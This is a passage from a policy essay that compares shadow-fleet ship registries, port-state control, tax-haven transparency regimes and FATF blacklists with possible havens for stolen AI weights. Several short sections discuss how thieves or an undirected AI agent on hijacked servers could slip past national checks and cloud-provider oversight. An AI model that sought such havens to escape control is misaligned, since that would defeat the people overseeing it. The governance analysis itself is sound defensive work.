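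Coastal states may also be worse off because Russia has been more willing to protect ships than to look after them. The gas carrier *Arctic Metagaz*, which CREA counts among the ships that joined Russia's register, suffered an explosion in the Mediterranean in March. Russia sent no salvage operation, and Libya, Malta and Italy had to deal with the wreck.

### What the registry data show

Lloyd's List, a shipping journal, coined the phrase "flags of deceit" for registries with even less oversight than the traditional flags of convenience. The journal reported that sanctioned tankers were moving to these registries, and that the ships were often older and used fake identification numbers. *Flags of Deceit* (Brunila, 2026) is the first quantitative study of this claim.

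Brunila, a researcher at Sciences Po in Paris, used a list of 807 sanctioned shadow-fleet ships as of 9 February 2026, 797 of which had flag data. The study linked each ship's past flags to its current ones and weighted the links so that a ship with many flags counted no more than a ship with few. For example, a ship with three past flags and one current flag adds a third of a departure to each of the three past countries and one arrival to the fourth. The study excluded cases where a ship returned to a flag it had used before.

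| Flag | Arrivals | Departures | Type of registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panama | 157.3 | 56.7 | Traditional open registry |
| Russia | 80.1 | 4.3 | National register |
| Sierra Leone | 61.6 | 4.6 | Newer, weaker registry |
| Cameroon | 51.8 | 3.3 | Newer, weaker registry |
| Liberia | 38.2 | 94.8 | Traditional open registry |
| Gabon | 31.0 | 25.1 | Newer, weaker registry |
| Marshall Islands | 4.4 | 69.8 | Traditional open registry |
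| Malta | 1.4 | 50.4 | Traditional open registry |

To find where ships were ending up, Brunila divided each country's arrivals by its departures plus one. Russia had the highest ratio, about 15, followed by Oman, Cameroon and Sierra Leone. Malta, the Marshall Islands and Liberia lost far more ships than they gained. Gabon gained and lost ships in nearly equal numbers, as one would expect of an intermediate stop.

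This supports the main claim, that the fleet moved from established registries to weaker ones and to Russia. Panama fits this claim less well, because it still had the most arrivals despite hundreds of removals. Some of those arrivals could be out-of-date entries, since the data list many ships under more than one current flag, but Brunila treats Panama as a continuing source of flags for the fleet.

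The study gave less support to the rest of the Lloyd's List account. The sanctioned ships averaged 20.6 years old, compared with about 13 for the world's tankers, but the study found little consistent difference in age between flags. All the identification numbers were valid, but they came from governments and official databases rather than the ships' own broadcasts, so their validity is little evidence about fraud at sea.

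The study also lists past flags in no particular order, so it can show that ships left Liberia's registry and ended up in Sierra Leone's or Russia's, but not which registries they passed through or how quickly. It does not separate genuine registrations from false ones. CREA's figures on individual ships are better evidence of the order in which ships changed flags. Brunila collected the data before the summer's rush to the Russian flag.

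### How far the comparison with AI goes

If stolen weights followed the tankers' path, closing off the most convenient hosting countries would send the thieves to countries with weaker checks. Further pressure might then drive them to a country whose government is strong enough to refuse outsiders' demands, where the weights would be harder to reach than before.

The last step depended on Russia having a stake in the ships. They carried its oil, and by February Sovcomflot was the true owner of about half the tankers that had moved to the Russian flag. A government might shelter thieves for a similar reason, if it wanted the model they had stolen. It seems to have less reason to protect an agent that nobody directs. If the agent's abilities were valuable, the government could copy the weights, run them under its own control and shut the original down.

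Ship & Bunker's *IMO Calls for Coordinated Action Against Fraudulent Ship Registries* (2026) reports that, because of false registries, companies selling fuel to ships can no longer trust a certificate of registry when checking for sanctions. A cloud company that asks its customers for company papers could face the same problem, and the country named on the papers might not know its name was being used.

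The comparison also fails in other ways. A tanker is a single object, a few football pitches long, that a navy can detain, and it keeps the same IMO number for life, whatever name or flag it takes. Model weights have no such number, and seizing one server would not affect copies elsewhere. Sending a file would also take far less time than the registries' 45 days between flags.

There is also no equivalent for servers of boarding a stateless ship. A tanker with forged papers loses its protection on the high seas because no country is sovereign there, but a server is almost always on some country's territory, and that country's sovereignty keeps foreign police out even if nobody knows who owns the machine or what it is running.

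## Port-state control: inspecting foreign ships on arrival

A navy generally needs the flag state's consent to board a properly registered ship on the high seas. A harbour inspector doesn't need that consent, because a ship in port is on the port state's territory. Under port-state control, the port state uses this power to inspect arriving foreign ships and detain dangerous ones until their owners fix the problems. It can do this without persuading a lax flag state to change anything.

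### From an oil spill to nine regional agreements

In March 1978 the Liberian-flagged tanker *Amoco Cadiz* ran aground off Brittany, broke into three and spilled more than 220,000 tons of crude oil. Deutsche Flagge's *History • Mission*, a German account of port-state control, attributes the accident to a steering gear failure, poor monitoring of the ship's condition, inadequate crew training and weak safety management. A careful flag state might have caught most of these problems.

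Eight North Sea states had just agreed in The Hague to inspect foreign ships, mainly for the crew's living and working conditions. In January 1982, maritime authorities signed a broader agreement, the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control (Paris MoU), which also covers safety at sea and pollution. According to the Paris MoU organization, public anger over the spill led to this broader agreement. It is an administrative agreement between maritime authorities, and 27 now take part, from Canada and most of coastal Europe. The group suspended Russia in May 2022.

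In *Port State Control or Sub-standard Ships*, the English judge Clarke attributes the growth of port-state control to a widespread view that many flag states lacked the means to regulate their ships and some also lacked the will. The IMO still treats the flag state as primarily responsible, and its *Port State Control* describes port inspections as a "second line of defence".

Nine regional agreements now cover almost all the world's maritime countries, and the US Coast Guard runs its own inspections. Regional agreements save effort because authorities can use one another's records. They also reduce the risk that a strict port will lose trade to a more relaxed one along the coast.

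Treaties normally bind only the states that accept them, so an owner might still hope to escape a safety convention by registering the ship in a country that never joined it. In section 2.4 of the Paris memorandum (Tractatenblad, the Dutch treaty series, 1996), the authorities promise to give ships from non-party states "no more favourable treatment". Inspectors in Paris MoU ports therefore hold these ships to the convention anyway. The port state is in effect setting a condition for the use of its port, as the EU does for its market with its data-protection law.

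### From risk profile to ban

Inspectors cannot board every ship, so they begin by working out which ones are likely to be in bad condition. Mejia, Cariou and Wolff (2010), in *Vessels at risk and the effectiveness of Port State Control inspections*, list the seven criteria that the Paris MoU adopted for use from 2011:

- the type of ship
- its age
- its flag
- the classification society that surveys it
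- the record of the company that operates it
- the number of deficiencies, meaning faults that inspectors recorded, in the past 36 months
- the number of detentions in the same period

The Paris MoU gives each ship a low, standard or high risk profile. A ship can count as low-risk only if its flag is on the MoU's white list and the flag state has shown that it has undergone an IMO audit.

Inspectors choose ships partly by their profile. Paris MoU's *The Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control* explains that each authority must inspect every foreign ship in the top category, "Priority I", that calls at its ports. Each authority must also contribute to the region's annual total of inspections.

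According to the Belgian legal reference Compendium Coast and Sea (2018), if an initial inspection gives clear grounds to suspect that the ship, its equipment or its crew falls short of the conventions, the inspector makes a more detailed one. The inspector sets a deadline for correcting any faults, and later inspectors check whether the owner has met it. If a fault is a clear hazard to safety, health or the environment, the authority can detain the ship.

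The last resort is a ban, which the Paris MoU calls a refusal of access. Its members issued 45 bans between 2023 and 2025, according to its 2025 annual report, *Port State Control*. They issued 33 for repeated detentions, 11 because the ship had not gone to the required repair yard, and one because the ship had sailed while under detention.

In 2025 inspectors carried out 16,474 inspections and found deficiencies in 9,879 of them, or about 60 percent. They detained ships in 688 inspections, or 4.18 percent, and issued 19 bans. Fire safety was the largest category, at about 17 percent of deficiencies.

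The Paris MoU's detention rate was 2.94 percent in 2020 and has stayed near 4 percent since 2022. Its chairman and secretary-general consider this a possible sign of declining standards, although they could not trace the increase to any particular kind of fault. The Tokyo MoU, the equivalent group for Asia and the Pacific, had a somewhat lower rate of 3.53 percent in 2025, with 1,255 detentions in 35,546 inspections, according to World Ports' *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*. It inspected about two thirds of the ships operating in the region.

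### How a flag gets onto the black list

The Paris MoU also grades flags, putting each one with at least 30 inspections over three years on a white, grey or black list. The lists for 2023 to 2025 have 40 white flags, 19 grey and 10 black.

Small numbers make a simple ranking by detention rate unfair. A flag with 30 inspections and three detentions may just have been unlucky. The Paris MoU therefore compares each flag's detentions with the number that chance could plausibly produce if the true rate were 7 percent. It calculates two limits:

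upper limit = Np + 0.5 + z√(Np(1 − p))

lower limit = Np − 0.5 − z√(Np(1 − p))

N is the number of inspections and p is the 7 percent yardstick, so Np is the expected number of detentions. The square root is the standard deviation, which is how far the count would typically differ from Np by chance. Setting z at 1.645 gives a 95 percent certainty level, and the 0.5 is a small correction because detentions come in whole numbers. A flag with more detentions than the upper limit goes on the black list, a flag with fewer than the lower limit goes on the white list, and the rest are grey.

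Liberian ships had 6,319 inspections, so the expected number of detentions is about 442. The standard deviation is about 20.3, and multiplying it by 1.645 gives a margin of 33.4. With the half-point correction, the limits are about 408 and 476. Inspectors detained Liberian ships 276 times, which is below the lower limit, so Liberia is on the white list.

For 138 inspections of Cameroon-flagged ships, the expected number of detentions is 9.7 and the limits are about 4 and 15. Inspectors detained the ships 44 times, nearly three times the upper limit. Cameroon would still be rated black if the yardstick were 25 percent.

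| Flag | Inspections | Detentions | Detention rate | Lower limit | Upper limit | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malta | 3,637 | 101 | 2.8% | 229 | 280 | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | 331 | 392 | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | 408 | 476 | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | 369 | 433 | White |
| Russia | 83 | 5 | 6.0% | 1 | 10 | Grey |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | – | 25 | Black |
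| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | – | 15 | Black |

Russia and Panama have almost the same detention rate but are on different lists. Panama has had enough inspections to make a true rate of 7 percent unlikely, but Russia's 83 inspections are too few to rule it out.

The largest open registries are all on the white list. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands accounted for 35 percent of the inspections in 2025, so this result rests on many ships. Open registration is evidently compatible with keeping ships in fair condition. These registries also have a business reason to maintain standards, because if a registry lost its place on the white list, none of its ships would qualify as low-risk.

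But a flag can get onto the white list without being significantly better than average. The formula compares flags with a yardstick of 7 percent, which is well above the actual average, although the report's explanatory note describes flags below the lower limit as significantly better than average. In 2025 inspectors detained 4.7 percent of the Liberian ships they inspected and 5.4 percent of the Panamanian ones, both worse than the average of 4.18 percent. If the Paris MoU used that average in its formula instead of 7 percent, with the same three-year figures, the Marshall Islands would stay white, Liberia would turn grey and Panama would be black. The committee that runs the Paris MoU chose the yardstick as a matter of policy, and it plans to introduce a new grading method in July 2027.

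The flags at the bottom would rank poorly by any plausible measure. The ten black-listed flags accounted for about 5 percent of inspections in 2025 but a fifth of detentions. They are Saint Kitts and Nevis, Palau, Togo, Guinea-Bissau, Belize, Vanuatu, Viet Nam, Comoros, Tanzania and Cameroon. Most of them are small or poor countries, and outsiders can't easily tell from detention figures whether a country doesn't care about its ships or can't afford to inspect them.

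### Whether inspections make ships safer

Shipowners seem to fix deficiencies after an inspection. *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections* (Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, 2008) examined 874 repeat inspections in Swedish records from 1996 to 2001 and found that a ship's reported deficiencies fell by 63 percent from one inspection to the next.

This is a large effect, but some of it may not be due to the inspection. A ship that happens to be in unusually bad shape when an inspector boards will tend to look better at the next inspection anyway. In addition, the study counts faults, and a ship with fewer recorded faults is not necessarily less likely to sink.

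The same three researchers later examined 42,071 inspections around the Indian Ocean from 2002 to 2009 to see whether particular faults persisted. Among ships inspected at least twice, an earlier fault in safety or fire equipment raised the probability that inspectors would find one again by 16.9 percentage points. Faults in working conditions and in the ship's structure persisted about as strongly. Paperwork faults persisted much less, presumably because they are cheap to correct. Inspection therefore seems to work least well on faults that are expensive to fix, which are often dangerous.

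The effect of inspections on accidents is harder to study. Inspectors choose ships that look risky, so the inspected ships might have more accidents than the others even if every inspection helped. Assigning inspections at random would solve this problem, but nobody does it. Mejia and colleagues add that accident data are poor and that nobody can observe an accident that an inspection prevented.

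Statistical studies try to get around this by comparing ships of similar age, type, size and flag. Knapp and Franses (2007), in *Econometric analysis on the effect of port state control inspections*, could measure an effect of inspections on the probability of very serious accidents, but not on that of serious or minor ones. Their next study, *Econometric analysis to differentiate effects of various ship safety inspections* (2008), found that inspections reduced accident risk more in South America, the Indian Ocean and Australia than in northern Europe, North America or the Caribbean. Detaining a ship mostly made no significant difference to its later risk. They suspected that poor coordination was partly to blame, because several regimes might inspect the same ship within a short time, and the repeat visits could add little.

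The most discouraging results come from *Shipping inspections, detentions, and incidents* (Heij and Knapp, 2019). The paper used worldwide records from 2010 to 2014, covering 158,187 inspections and 8,874 serious or very serious accidents, to estimate each ship's risk of detention and of an accident. The two risks were barely correlated. Inspectors were more likely to detain older and smaller ships, but newer and larger ships were more likely to have serious accidents. Once the model included a ship's other characteristics and its accident history, data on past inspections and detentions did not help predict serious accidents.

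Inspections may still be useful despite this result. If inspectors pick ships that are more dangerous than the model can detect and then make them safer, the two effects could cancel out. The study is stronger evidence that inspectors are choosing the wrong ships. Heij and Knapp tested their estimates on accidents in the first three months of 2018. Adding accident risk to the selection method made it 30 to 50 percent better at picking ships that went on to have an accident, depending on how many ships were up for inspection.

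TradeWinds, a shipping news outlet, reports that more than 70 percent of ships in serious incidents in 2020 or 2021 had not undergone a port-state inspection that year. This figure means little unless we know what share of all ships went without an inspection. The Tokyo MoU cites a falling accident rate in its region as proof that its inspections work, but it is judging its own programme, and better ships and navigation equipment could also have reduced accidents.

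There is good evidence that port-state control gets owners to repair their ships, and weaker evidence that it prevents the worst accidents. The first result may be more useful to a government worried about a haven, because it means that inspectors in one country can change how owners behave even when the owners have chosen a flag state that requires little of them.

### Ships that never call, and rules that inspectors can apply

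Port-state control does not reach ships that stay out of port. The Paris MoU's leaders warn in the 2025 report about ships that operate outside legitimate oversight and pass through members' coastal waters without calling at a port. Such ships may be substandard, and they can collide or spill oil on the way past.

The shadow fleet's flags show how large this gap is. Inspectors in the Paris region saw only two Gabon-flagged ships in 2025, although Gabon had been registering tankers in the Russian oil trade. They inspected Russian-flagged ships four times. Gabon is on none of the lists, including the black list, because too few of its ships arrive to be graded. A registry can therefore avoid a bad grade by attracting ships that do not call at European ports.

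A bad grade does not drive every shipowner away from a flag. Cameroon has the worst record on the black list, yet it still attracted many of the sanctioned tankers. Port-state control depends on owners needing the port, so a flag's poor reputation in European ports matters little to an owner whose ships do not use them. False flags also weaken port-state control, because a detention under a forged flag may count against a country that never registered the ship.

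Inspectors also need standards to check ships against. The Paris memorandum lists the treaties that apply, including conventions on safety at sea, pollution, crew training and how heavily a ship may be loaded. Inspectors in Rotterdam and Lisbon can therefore apply the same requirements for fire doors and lifeboats. Some of the conventions do not cover ships below 500 tons, so for those ships the authorities instead make sure that they are not "clearly hazardous".

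Inspectors in different countries record different kinds of faults, even under shared rules. In the Indian Ocean data, faults recorded in Australia were 9.4 percentage points more likely to concern safety or fire equipment than those recorded in the region's smaller inspecting countries, after allowing for differences between the ships. Mejia and colleagues suggest that each authority has its own priorities.

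AI inspectors would need similarly concrete rules about what to look for, and governments would have to decide what counts as a port for AI. Port inspections also miss tankers that never call at the inspecting country's ports, and AI inspections would have the same gap. A stolen model can serve customers or attack victims in one country while running on hardware in another, so inspectors could check their own country's data centres thoroughly and never find the machines running it.

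## Tax havens, bank secrecy and financial blacklists

Harbour inspectors can board a ship when it arrives, but money can stay in a foreign bank for decades while its owner lives elsewhere. The owner's tax office has nothing to inspect unless the bank reports the account. Since 2009 governments have responded mainly by obtaining information from banks in havens and by publishing lists of countries with inadequate controls on money laundering.

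### How bank secrecy hid income

French banks automatically tell the French tax authorities how much interest they have paid to French households, but Swiss banks used to tell them nothing, and Swiss law protected this secrecy. Owning a Swiss account was legal, but owners were supposed to declare the income, and few did. Alstadsæter, Godar and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* that owners failed to declare around 90 percent of offshore wealth before the 2010s, based on US Senate investigations, Swiss statistics and leaked bank records.

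From the late 1990s the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, urged havens to sign treaties that would let foreign tax offices request bank information. Most havens declined. After the financial crisis left governments short of money, the G20 countries threatened in April 2009 to impose sanctions on any haven that did not sign at least 12 such treaties. Within five days every haven had promised to do so, and by the end of the year they had signed more than 300. The G20 declared that the era of bank secrecy was over.

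Tax treaties gave tax offices only limited access to foreign bank information. French officials had to name a taxpayer and have documented grounds for suspicion, so they could not ask Switzerland for a list of French account holders. Such grounds are hard to get when the evidence is in the bank. The United States had more than 80 tax treaties but made only 894 requests for information from 2006 to 2010. In 2008, one Swiss bank admitted to having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

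Almost a third of the treaties that havens signed in 2009 were with other havens. These agreements helped them reach 12 treaties without conceding much.

### Where the deposits went

In August 2009 France and Switzerland agreed to share bank information on request. Over the following months, secret recordings caught one of the richest people in France talking to a wealth manager about two undeclared Swiss accounts worth $160 million. The manager suggested moving the money to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had agreed to share information with France. The recordings reached the newspapers, and the money went back to France.

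Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy*, tested whether other tax evaders had the same idea. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, gave them confidential figures for 13 havens, including Switzerland, Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands. The figures showed how much the residents of each country had on deposit in each haven, quarter by quarter, from the end of 2003 to the middle of 2011. Their basic equation was:

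log(deposits) = α + β × treaty + γ + θ + ε

Each observation is one pair of countries, such as France and Switzerland, in one quarter. The treaty variable is 1 if the two have an information-sharing treaty and 0 otherwise. γ is constant for each pair and accounts for lasting influences such as distance or a shared language. θ is the same for all pairs in a given quarter and accounts for worldwide shocks such as the financial crisis. α is a constant and ε is the unexplained remainder. β therefore measures how deposits changed after a treaty, compared with pairs that had none.

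Johannesen and Zucman estimated that a treaty reduced deposits by about 11 percent (β = −0.116). Some deposits belong to companies that had no reason to fear the treaties. If tax evaders owned half the deposits, as the two economists assume, the evaders' deposits fell by about 22 percent.

Most of the money that moved went to other havens. Total deposits in havens held steady at around $2.7 trillion from 2007 to 2011, but individual havens gained or lost heavily. Guernsey signed 19 treaties that met the OECD's standard and lost 15 percent of its deposits, while Cyprus signed two and gained 60 percent.

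Johannesen and Zucman found that "deposits go to the least compliant havens". To trace the shift, they counted how many treaties each country had with other havens. When France signed a treaty with one more haven, French deposits rose by 1.2 percent in havens that had no treaty with France, but not in havens that had one. The increase was 1.8 percent in havens that had also stayed out of an EU scheme for taxing savings.

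The two economists also checked deposits that banks hold with one another, which tax evaders do not own. Treaties had no effect on these, so a general decline in the havens that signed is unlikely to explain the fall in other deposits. The evidence that deposits shifted to other havens is somewhat weaker than the evidence that treaties reduced deposits in the havens that signed. When the economists allowed for everything that changed from year to year in each country and each haven, they still found a modest fall but could no longer detect the shift. Their data leave out shares and bonds, and an account that a French saver holds through a Panamanian shell company counts as Panamanian.

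Swiss records for EU residents give little sign that savers instead left their money in Switzerland and started paying tax on it. The share of interest that account holders declared rose over the period, but no faster among residents of countries that had signed a treaty, and it remained at around 10 to 20 percent.

Tankers moved from Liberia's register to Gabon's in much the same way. In both cases, pressure on one haven brought business to another, which gave the remaining havens a reason to concede as little as possible. Johannesen and Zucman recommended that havens sign treaties with all countries, so that evaders would have nowhere to move their money.

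### A threat to the banks themselves

In 2010 the United States passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which put pressure directly on foreign banks instead of foreign governments. Under section 1471 of the US *Internal Revenue Code*, anyone making certain payments to a foreign bank must withhold 30 percent as tax unless the bank meets the act's conditions.

To avoid the tax, a bank normally agrees to find out which of its accounts belong to Americans. Each year it reports the holder's name, address and taxpayer number, along with the account number and balance. It must also identify any substantial American owners of foreign companies that hold accounts. Individuals with $50,000 or less on deposit at the bank are generally exempt.

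If a bank's own country forbids reporting, the act requires the bank to ask the customer to waive that protection and to close the account if the customer refuses. A participating bank must also withhold 30 percent from some payments it passes on to non-participating banks, so those banks cannot easily avoid the tax by using a participating bank as a go-between.

A bank with no dealings in American markets could have ignored all this, but very few international banks were in that position. FATCA came into force in 2014, and by 2022 the United States had agreements with 113 countries to support it.

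Other governments then built their own similar system, the Common Reporting Standard (CRS). As Parrinello (2026) explains in *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency*, banks and other financial institutions identify accounts that belong to residents of other participating countries and report the balances and income to their own tax authority. That authority sends the information to the account holder's home country every year, whether or not anyone suspects wrongdoing.

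Countries began exchanging information in 2017, and 125 tax administrations were taking part by 2025. The large offshore centres joined, except the United States. For 2022, institutions reported about €12.6 trillion.

### How far tax evasion fell

Rich people kept most of their offshore money abroad. Godar and Vergara (2026) report in *Offshore Wealth and Uneven Transparency* that households held around 7 percent of their financial wealth offshore throughout 2001 to 2023. Faye, Godar and colleagues found in *Global Offshore Wealth, 2001–2023* that the money moved between centres, with Switzerland's share falling and the shares of Asian centres, Britain and the United States rising.

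Tax offices became able to see more of this wealth. The best evidence comes from Denmark. In *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World*, Boas, Johannesen and colleagues matched every report from foreign banks to Danish residents' incomes, wealth and international bank transfers. Some evaders moved money back to Denmark, some began to declare their foreign income, and auditors caught others. Moving money back had the largest effect. Altogether, automatic exchange closed about 70 percent of the gap between the tax Danes owed on offshore wealth and the tax they paid.

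In a worldwide estimate for the EU Tax Observatory, a research institute in Paris, Alstadsæter and colleagues noted that institutions had reported $12 trillion through the CRS for 2021. The Observatory had used a different method to estimate that residents of participating countries held the same amount offshore. The match does not prove that the CRS captures all offshore wealth.

The match was partly a coincidence. In the Danish data, about 30 percent of the reported wealth belonged to investment funds, listed companies and other firms rather than households. Some reports were also missing. A Danish household that moved money to or from its own foreign account in two successive years must still have had the account at the end of the first year, but in about 30 percent of such cases the foreign country had sent no report.

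Alstadsæter and colleagues therefore assumed that 30 percent of offshore household wealth worldwide goes unreported, and calculated three scenarios for how much escapes tax.

| Scenario | Untaxed share of unreported wealth | Untaxed share of reported wealth | Untaxed share of all offshore wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 0% | 15% |
| Central | 90% | 0% | 27% |
| High | 100% | 10% | 37% |

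In the central scenario, 30 percent of offshore wealth is unreported and 90 percent of that evades tax, which amounts to 27 percent of all offshore wealth. The share was around 90 percent before the reforms, so evasion has fallen by a factor of about three.

This is a striking success if it is right, but most of the figures in the table are assumptions, and the 30 percent comes from one country with a capable tax office. The two results also rely on the same Danish records, so neither independently confirms the other. Oxfam's (2026) more recent figure of $3.55 trillion in untaxed offshore wealth in 2024 is based on the Observatory's scenarios, not on a new measurement.

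Newer research suggests that results worldwide are more uneven. *Did Automatic Exchange of Information End Bank Secrecy*, by Boas, Collin and colleagues, uses CRS totals from 26 countries. For those with the most detailed data, the CRS captured between 38 and 93 percent of estimated offshore wealth. Coverage and data quality had improved substantially over time.

Poorer countries have benefited least. To receive information under the CRS, a country normally has to collect and send information too, and many tax offices lack the staff, computers or data protection to do this. Godar and Vergara estimate that 48 percent of the offshore wealth of people in the Middle East and North Africa is outside any automatic exchange. The figure is 37 percent for sub-Saharan Africa and close to zero for Europe and North America.

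### What still escapes

Tax evaders have kept exploiting gaps in the rules, most clearly by buying property. The Common Reporting Standard (CRS) covers financial assets but not real estate. Parrinello reports that about 9 percent of the money that left tax havens between 2013 and 2016, roughly $45 billion, went into British real estate.

Leaked records show the same problem in Dubai, where foreigners owned property worth $136 billion in 2020. Researchers matched the Norwegian owners to their tax returns. Of the 227 tax residents of Norway who should have declared their property, only 66 had.

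By January 2026, 26 countries had committed to exchanging information on real estate and 76 on crypto-assets, with the first exchanges expected in 2028. The real-estate agreement is weaker because it covers only information governments already have readily available.

People can also avoid detection by holding money through companies. In a sample of 16 countries, companies and other legal entities held only 3 percent of the reported accounts but 48 percent of the money. Banks must identify the owners of a "passive" company, which only holds investments, but not those of a company that runs an active business. The company declares which kind it is, and the bank is supposed to check. Even when the owners are reportable, tax offices often can't identify them. Danish and British officials could match only about 60 percent of passive entities to their true owners. For accounts in an individual's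 own name, match rates ranged from 82 to 96 percent across the countries that supplied figures.

The duty to report can also fall on someone with little reason to be honest. In *When Bankers Become Informants*, Bomare and Collin (2025) studied leaked records from an Isle of Man bank. According to Parrinello's summary, funds, trust companies and wealth managers, rather than the bank, had the duty to report 81 percent of the wealth that residents of participating countries kept there. Clients control some of these firms, so they in effect report on themselves. Bomare and Collin also found that clients at greater risk of exposure closed their accounts in advance.

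Wealthy people can buy a new nationality, in some places for as little as $100,000, so that their bank reports their accounts to the new country instead of the one where they owe tax. After some countries began selling citizenship, deposits from those countries in tax havens rose by about 50 percent.

The biggest gap is the United States, the world's largest financial centre, which has never joined the CRS. Under FATCA it receives detailed information from foreign banks but sends back much less. American banks do not have to report the people behind company accounts. According to Godar and Vergara, Latin Americans keep 44 percent of their offshore wealth in the United States. Automatic exchange formally covers 76 percent of their offshore wealth, but if wealth in the United States remains hidden in practice, coverage falls to 44 percent.

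Enforcement also depends on the haven, because German officials, for example, can audit a German bank but not one in Singapore. The haven gains no tax revenue from catching another country's evaders. Research that Parrinello cites found that strong enforcement by havens raised the amount of money evaders brought home by up to 73 percent, while evaders did not respond at all where enforcement was weak. A haven's participation in the CRS is therefore poor evidence that it complies with the standard.

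Governments have had less success with companies than with individuals. Alstadsæter and colleagues estimate that multinationals shifted $1 trillion of profits to tax havens in 2022. In 2021 more than 140 countries and territories agreed that multinationals should pay at least 15 percent tax on their profits, but exemptions roughly halved the expected revenue. In 2025 the G7 agreed to exempt American multinationals from key parts of the tax, according to the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group. The wider group of countries behind the tax accepted a version of this exemption in January 2026. International Tax Review's *This week in tax* cites estimates that the deal will cost other countries billions, though the head of one tax-fairness group defends it as a "necessary evil".

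### How a country gets onto a financial blacklist

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets the international standards against money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons of mass destruction. The G7 created it in 1989, and more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards. It cannot fine anyone, and its standards are not a treaty.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) works mainly through peer review. Officials from other countries examine a country's laws, visit to see how well its banks, regulators and courts apply them, and publish a report with ratings. A country with serious weaknesses can end up on one of two lists. Countries on the grey list have agreed to fix specific faults by set deadlines, and FATF monitors them until they do (FATF, 2026). The black list is for countries with the most serious failings. FATF asks its members to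 treat dealings with these countries as high-risk or, in the worst cases, to take countermeasures.

After FATF's June 2026 meeting, 22 jurisdictions were on its grey list, and North Korea, Iran and Myanmar were on its black list, according to Sanction Scanner's *FATF Plenary June 2026* (2026). Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq had just joined the grey list, and Algeria and Namibia had left. FATF had added Kuwait and Papua New Guinea in February.

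Banks impose much of the penalty for being grey-listed, even though FATF does not tell them to avoid customers in listed countries. Their own regulators expect them to assess each customer's risk, and a listing is an easy sign of risk to use. A bank may ask these customers for more documents, delay their payments or charge them more. Large banks that make international payments for smaller foreign banks may decide that serving one in a listed country is no longer worth the trouble. Each bank acts to protect itself, but the combined effect can be expensive for the country's whole economy.

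### Whether listing works

In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), the political scientist Julia Morse found that countries on FATF's lists were quicker than others to criminalize terrorist financing as FATF requires. Morse argues that pressure from banks and investors was a large part of the reason. The IMF working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) estimated that grey-listing reduces the flow of foreign capital into a country by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP.

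That effect is larger than many countries' defence and education budgets combined. The estimate may be too high, since countries that FATF lists often have other problems that would put off investors, but even a much smaller loss would worry a finance minister. South Africa and Nigeria joined the grey list in February 2023 and came off it in October 2025, along with Mozambique and Burkina Faso, after completing their action plans (FATF 2025).

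Critics reply that much of this compliance consists of passing laws without enforcing them. A parliament can pass a model law within months, but training investigators and convicting money launderers takes years and may threaten powerful people. Morse's evidence is mostly about laws, so it does not show whether the flow of dirty money has shrunk. The round of FATF reviews whose first reports came out in October 2025 puts more emphasis on results, which suggests that FATF accepts part of the criticism.

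Another objection is that blacklisting mostly harms people who have nothing to do with the faults FATF found. When a bank stops serving a small, poor country, it cuts off honest traders and families who depend on money from relatives abroad. The country may also have failed its review because it could not afford enough regulators, and losing foreign capital makes it harder to hire more.

FATF also seems to treat powerful countries more gently. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023 over the invasion of Ukraine, yet Russia was not on the black list in June 2026. The United States has never been on either list, despite the gaps in what its banks report. FATF has listed some sizeable economies, including South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. But its members decide by consensus, and a listing works by threatening a country's access to the main financial centres. No other country seems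 able to make that threat against the United States, which runs the largest of those centres.

### A blacklist for ship registries

RUSI proposes using the same pressure on the countries that flag the shadow fleet. FATF's reviewers would examine how well each country supervises its ship registry, and a bad result would count towards listing the country. Registries would have to identify each ship's beneficial owner, check the owner against sanctions lists, verify the ship's insurance and check the backgrounds of the people who run the registry.

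FATF already requires countries to freeze the assets of people and companies under UN sanctions for financing weapons programmes. A ship can arguably count as such an asset, so a registry that registers one without checking its owner may be breaking this rule. Reviewers in the Asia-Pacific region have begun to look at this, and in 2024 they described the Marshall Islands' register as "well regulated" but found that Nauru did too little to make sure its register enforced UN sanctions.

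RUSI also wants FATF to hold countries responsible for the private registry companies they host. The United Arab Emirates would then be responsible for the company that ran Gabon's register. This would close a gap left by putting pressure on Gabon alone, which the company could avoid by moving its business to another small country.

The proposal has a serious limit because FATF's rules cover UN sanctions, such as those on North Korea, while the measures against Russian oil come from Western governments. RUSI argues that better checks would expose ships under either kind of sanction. That is plausible, but a registry could identify a tanker's Russian connections and still lawfully accept it. A listing would also do little about forged flags or ships that have moved to Russia's own register.

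### Why access to markets mattered, and why banks did

The G20 and the United States both made threats, a year apart, with very different results. Havens could satisfy the G20 by signing 12 agreements, some of them with other havens. The American law, FATCA, penalized every bank that failed to report, regardless of its country's secrecy laws. A bank in a haven had to choose between American customers who wanted secrecy and access to American markets, which was usually worth much more.

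The Common Reporting Standard (CRS) reduced displacement by bringing in nearly all the large centres. Once Switzerland, Singapore and Hong Kong all reported, tax evaders gained little by moving money from one to another. The United States is the main exception, because no other market is large enough to put the same pressure on American banks that the United States put on foreign ones.

None of this would have worked without banks. There are far fewer banks than customers, they already have to know who their customers are, and they need other banks to move money across borders. Most also have a licence and a reputation to lose. The system is weakest where one of these conditions is missing, as when a client controls the firm meant to report on them, or where people can hold wealth without a bank, as owners of flats in Dubai can.

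Nussbaum suggests that cloud companies could be the equivalent for AI. They rent computers to customers around the world, usually know who pays, and would not want to lose access to the American market or American chips. Thieves who ran a stolen model on their own hardware would be more like the owner of a flat in Dubai, and an agent on a hijacked server would have no account for the cloud company to report.

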